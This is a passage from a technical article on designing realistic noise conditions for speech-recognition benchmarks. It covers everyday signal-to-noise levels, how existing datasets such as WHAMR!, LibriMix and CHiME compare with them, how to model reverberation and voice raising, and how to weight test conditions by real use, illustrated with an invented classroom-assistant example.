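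Newer methods may improve the data. For *Reasons for ceiling ratings in real-life evaluations of hearing aids*, Schinkel-Bielefeld, Ritslev and Lelic (2023) collected SNR estimates from the hearing aids of 17 people during two weeks of normal use. *A method for realistic, conversational signal-to-noise ratio estimation* describes placing a microphone on the talker's cheek, where it picks up the voice well above the noise. The researchers then use a measured impulse response to calculate how strong the voice is at a distance.

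Most of these figures describe people with hearing loss, who may avoid noisy places and whose friends may speak louder to them. *The Acoustic Environments in Which Older Adults Wear Their Hearing Aids* concludes from such recordings that people generally wear their aids in favourable conditions. The loudest moments are also the most likely to be missing from the data, because the wearer may not hear the phone's prompt and the researchers may be unable to find the speech in the recording.

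The level of the voice at a device depends strongly on how far the microphone is from the mouth. Compared with a listener 1 metre away, a phone 10 cm from the mouth receives the direct voice at a level 20 dB higher, and a smart speaker 4 metres away receives it 12 dB lower. Designers of speech AI can therefore start from everyday SNRs at the ear, but they have to adjust them for the device.

### Levels in existing tests

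WHAM! is a widely used collection of recordings that mix pairs of talkers with background noise, made for programs that separate voices. *WHAMR!* (Maciejewski, Wichern and colleagues, 2019) added simulated echo to it. According to *Convolutive Prediction for Monaural Speech Dereverberation and Noisy-Reverberant Speaker Separation* (2021), the louder talker's level in WHAMR! is between −6 and 3 dB relative to the noise, and the other talker can be up to 5 dB quieter than the first.

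LibriMix, a similar collection, combines audiobook readings with WHAM! noise and sets the loudness of each sound separately. Each talker is between −33 and −25 LUFS (a standard loudness scale), and the noise is between −38 and −30. A talker is therefore 5 dB louder than the noise on average, with a range of −3 to 13 dB. If the second talker also counts as noise, the SNR is much lower, at about −1 dB when the talkers are equally loud and the noise is 5 dB below each.

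The table compares these levels with everyday ones. The shares for WHAMR! and LibriMix assume that the program picks evenly from each range.

| Source of the levels | SNR | Share below 0 dB |
|---|---|---|
| Daily life of older adults with hearing loss | Mostly 2 to 14 dB | 7.5% |
| LibriMix, one talker against the noise | −3 to 13 dB | 7% |
| WHAMR!, louder talker against the noise | −6 to 3 dB | 67% |
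| CHiME-2 commands | Six levels from −6 to 9 dB | 33% |
| Speech Robust Bench, white noise | Four levels from 0 to 30 dB | 0% |
| RSA-Bench, if it matched the levels | 0 to about −6 dB | 75% |

A test with mostly negative SNRs can still be useful for comparing methods, but its average score is a poor estimate of everyday performance.

Levels also vary between studies that use the same noise. *Single-Microphone Speaker Separation and Voice Activity Detection in Noisy and Reverberant Environments* (2024) mixes in WHAM! noise at SNRs of 0 to 15 dB, and *A Switching Mechanism for Selecting Environment-Adaptive Personalized Gains in Hearing Aids* (2026) uses −5 to 10 dB. In the hearing-aid study, a speech detector's score on audiobook speech rose from 78% at the lowest SNR to 92% at the highest. With noise from DEMAND, another collection of location recordings, the score changed much less. An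 SNR range therefore defines a test's difficulty only if the designer also names the noise.

### Starting from the place and the user

Ribas, Vincent and Calvo (2016), in *A study of speech distortion conditions in real scenarios*, propose that designers first specify the application, the place, the device and its distance from the talker, then work out the echo, noise and SNR from those. They object to tests that choose noise and echo independently, because some combinations might never occur in practice.

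For the classroom assistant, two targets might be ten-year-olds giving commands to a tablet 40 cm away during group work, and ten-year-olds calling to a speaker on the teacher's desk from up to 7 metres away. These need separate tests, even though the room and the children are the same.

The next step is to record the place with the device in its usual position. For CHiME-3, Barker and colleagues recorded half an hour of background sound at each of four spots in each type of place, holding the tablet as a user would. A project for schools could do the same in several classrooms, on a fixed timetable. If researchers record only when something interesting happens, they can't tell how often chairs scrape or people shout.

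A product for many kinds of place may need a smaller selection. *NOPE-HYPE* describes a way to reduce 12 DEMAND environments to a few representative ones. It measures the distance *d* between the average spectra of any two environments, then searches for the set *P* that minimises either the largest or the average distance from an environment *e* to the nearest member of the set:

$$\min_{P}\, \max_{e}\, d(e, P) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \min_{P}\, \frac{1}{12} \sum_{e} d(e, P)$$

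Most of the benefit came from the first three environments, and the researchers then used a café, a laundry and a car. The first rule ensures that no environment is too far from one in the test. The second is suited to estimating typical performance, though the designer should also weight each environment by how much people use the product there. Both rules compare only spectra, so a room full of talking children would be treated the same as a steady hiss with the same spectrum. A designer should also compare timing and the presence of speech.

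Designers should avoid separating sounds that occur together. A continuous recording of group work, for example, preserves the way one loud table makes the others louder. If the designer has to overlay separate clips, they can at least use notes from the real setting to decide which sounds overlap, how often and for how long.

The mixture should also include some background sound from before the command. An always-on device has already picked up sound from the room, which its software may use to estimate the noise. CHiME-3 allowed systems to use up to five seconds of sound before each sentence.

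### Setting the level

SNRs measured at the device's own microphone are the best source of levels. A designer who knows only how loud a place is can estimate the SNR from a formula that Ribas and colleagues give. For someone speaking to a listener one metre away, in noise between 45 and 82 dB, it reduces to

$$\text{SNR} = L + C\,(N - 45) - N$$

Here *N* is the noise level and *L* is the person's speech level in a quiet place, usually 53 to 59 dB at one metre. *C* is how much they raise their voice for each extra decibel of noise, usually 0.5 to 0.7 dB. All levels are A-weighted, so low frequencies count for less, roughly as they do in human hearing.

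With *L* = 56 and *C* = 0.6, noise of 55 dB gives an SNR of 7 dB, and noise of 75 dB gives −1 dB. If the designer left the speech at its quiet level, the SNR in 75 dB noise would be −19 dB. The formula doesn't apply directly to a device that overhears a conversation. If the device is 4 metres from someone talking to a neighbour 1 metre away, the direct voice is 12 dB weaker at the device than at the neighbour.

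Ribas and colleagues showed how much this matters by raising the CHiME-2 commands, which all had the same speech level, to the levels people would use in the noise. They left the noise unchanged. In the noisiest test set, the SNR rose from −5.5 to 5.2 dB, and the keyword accuracy of an old, simple recogniser rose from 49% to 82%. The difference in accuracy between the noisiest and quietest sets shrank from 34 percentage points to 5. The original test had therefore greatly exaggerated how much less accurate the recogniser would be in a noisy home than in a quiet one. Turning up the speech corrects only its loudness, however, so designers should, where possible, use speech from people who could hear the noise.

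Real levels also vary continuously. Ribas and colleagues point out that if a test uses only 0, 5 and 10 dB, a system trained at exactly those levels may have an unfair advantage. Fixed levels make it easy to plot errors against noise, but a test meant to forecast performance in real use should sample levels from the whole measured distribution.

### Adding echo, distance and the device

Distance changes both the SNR and the balance between the direct voice and its echoes. The usual measure of echo is reverberation time, the time a sound takes to fade by 60 dB. Ribas and colleagues collected published values of 0.2 to 1.3 seconds for classrooms, 0.4 to 0.8 for kitchens and 0.05 for cars.

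In a classroom measuring 10 by 8 by 3 metres with a reverberation time of 0.6 seconds, the formulas give a direct voice about 8 dB stronger than the echoes at half a metre and about 10 dB weaker at 4 metres. Turning down a close recording to simulate a distant child would therefore leave out most of the echo.

If possible, the impulse response for the speech should come from the same room as the noise. ARTE includes a measured response for most of its scenes, but only for a talker 1.3 metres straight ahead, so other distances need new measurements.

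The designer should measure the finished audio instead of trusting the settings. *Single-Microphone Speaker Separation and Voice Activity Detection in Noisy and Reverberant Environments* reports that WHAMR! sounded less reverberant than its stated reverberation times implied, which is why the paper also uses data built for the study. After measuring, the designer should apply the real device's noise suppression and compression to the mixture, in the same order as the device.

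### Controls and a live check

To separate the effect of more sources from that of more total noise, the designer can test all nine combinations of one, two or four sources with a total SNR of 10, 5 or 0 dB. Even at the same total SNR, some of the effect of adding sources will come from their filling the quiet gaps in the noise.

Generated noise is a useful reference. If a recogniser does much worse with recorded background sound than with steady noise of the same average spectrum and SNR, the timing or content of the recorded sound must matter.

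Finally, the designer should collect live noisy recordings with the same device and kind of user, on enough separate occasions to give a useful margin of error, which 20 clips can't do. The designer should then compare results on the mixtures and the live recordings, including the size of the errors, the ranking of systems, the benefit of any fix and the types of failure. If the designer adjusts the mixtures to match these recordings, the final check needs a new set, because the first is no longer independent evidence.

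### Stress tests and forecasts

A benchmark meant to find the point where a system fails may use sound levels that users rarely encounter. If the aim is instead to estimate how many failures users will experience, each condition has to be weighted by how often it occurs. Systems can therefore rank differently for the two purposes, even when the scores in each condition are the same.

Suppose a school is choosing between two recognisers, with these invented word error rates (WERs):

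| SNR | System A | System B | Share of words spoken to the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| +15 dB | 5% | 9% | 60% |
| +5 dB | 8% | 10% | 30% |
| 0 dB | 25% | 15% | 8% |
| −6 dB | 60% | 30% | 2% |

System B is clearly better as a stress test would measure it. If WER changes evenly between the tested levels, A passes 20% at about 1.5 dB and B only at −2 dB. A plain average also favours B, at 16% against 24.5%. But the plain average treats −6 dB as a quarter of all use, when it is actually a fiftieth. The forecast multiplies each error rate *e* by its share of use *w*:

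$$\text{A: } 0.60 \times 5 + 0.30 \times 8 + 0.08 \times 25 + 0.02 \times 60 = 8.6\%$$

$$\text{B: } 0.60 \times 9 + 0.30 \times 10 + 0.08 \times 15 + 0.02 \times 30 = 10.2\%$$

System A would therefore make fewer errors over a school year, even though it is nearly useless in the loudest moments.

The forecast also depends on the share of words at −6 dB, which is the hardest figure to measure. If that share were 7% instead of 2%, with the extra 5 points taken from the quietest condition, A's forecast would rise to 11.4% and B's to 11.3%. Usage logs may understate the share, because children who find that an assistant fails in noise may stop using it there. The designer should therefore also count the occasions when people want to use the product but don't.

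Some errors also do more harm than others. Suppose the noisiest moments include calls for help when a child is hurt, so an error at −6 dB does *c* times as much harm as an ordinary one. The expected harm is then 7.4 + 1.2*c* for A and 9.6 + 0.6*c* for B, so B is better when *c* is above about 3.7. When *c* is 10, the totals are 19.4 for A and 15.6 for B. Someone has to choose *c*, and should report it separately from the measured frequencies so that others can disagree with the choice.

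A forecast works better with a few hundred clips recorded in each condition and the results weighted afterwards by each condition's share of real use. The same clips can then serve as a stress test. If the test set instead matched real use, and only 2% of that use were at −6 dB, a set of 1,000 clips would have just 20 at that level.

Researchers in other areas already base test levels on field measurements. For example, *Listening efficiency in adult cochlear-implant users compared with normally-hearing controls* tests people at 20, 10 and 4 dB. However, many systems may do well at such levels, which makes it hard to tell them apart. A benchmark can include a few harder conditions to reveal differences, as long as it doesn't report those conditions as typical.

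### The costs of natural recordings

Live recordings take a lot of work. In CHiME-3, people marked the start and end of every sentence by hand, and listeners then checked all 4,560 recordings against the text and found reading mistakes in 59. That was an easy case because the talkers read from a script, and transcribing children who interrupt each other takes far longer.

Recording also raises privacy problems. The older adults in Iowa and Illinois could take off their recorders in confidential situations, and one volunteer dropped out rather than record other people's voices. The recordings therefore probably under-represent arguments and distressed children, though an assistant may need to work in those situations. Recording only the background avoids some of the transcription but not the privacy problem, since the background often includes voices.

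A natural recording also captures only one place and time. The first two CHiME challenges used a single family's living room, and the recordings by Pearsons and colleagues are almost 50 years old. Once a collection is public, developers may train on it. These problems are good reasons to spread a small budget over many places and keep some recordings private, but weaker reasons to skip live recordings altogether, because about a hundred clips can reveal a large error in a synthetic test.

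Synthetic tests are also repeatable, which helps developers diagnose errors. Barker and colleagues note that the difficulty of a live recording depends on many factors that nobody can control and that are hard even to estimate. If an assistant mishears "page nine" in a real lesson, the cause could be a scraping chair, the child's pronunciation or the child's distance from the microphone. With a mixture, the developer can remove the scrape, delay it by half a second or lower it by 3 dB, then run the same command again. The developer can also repeat the whole test after every software update, or add a rare sound such as a fire alarm to a hundred commands.

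### What a benchmark report should state

An SNR should be reported with the method used to compute it, because different methods can give different values for the same clip. If someone talks for half of a clip, averaging the speech power over the whole clip gives an SNR 3 dB lower than averaging only while they talk. For its long sentences, CHiME-2 uses a third method, the median over 0.2-second windows. A-weighting also matters, because it lowers the noise level by 7 dB in the Sydney library but by only 3 dB in one of the food courts.

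Here is an invented example of the details that a report on the classroom assistant might give:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Aim | Forecast of errors in group work, with a separate stress test |
| Users and device | Pupils aged 9 to 11, tablet 40 cm away, noise suppression on |
| Speech | Commands read in a quiet room, with no adjustment to noise except loudness |
| Interfering sounds | 40 hours from 20 classrooms, on a fixed timetable, absent from the systems' known training data |
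| Mixing | Continuous scenes, no loops, echo measured in the same rooms |
| Levels | A-weighted SNR while the child is talking, measured after mixing, with the full distribution |
| Controls | Steady noise with the same spectrum and SNR, and one to four sources at a fixed total level |
| Results | Error rate, number of clips and margin of error for each condition, with missed, wrong and invented words counted separately |
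| Weights | Share of commands in each condition, how the researchers measured it, and any extra cost for serious errors |
| Live check | 300 commands from 10 other classrooms, with the difference in error rates and ranking |

Separate results for each condition let a school with noisier classrooms apply its own weights without repeating the test.
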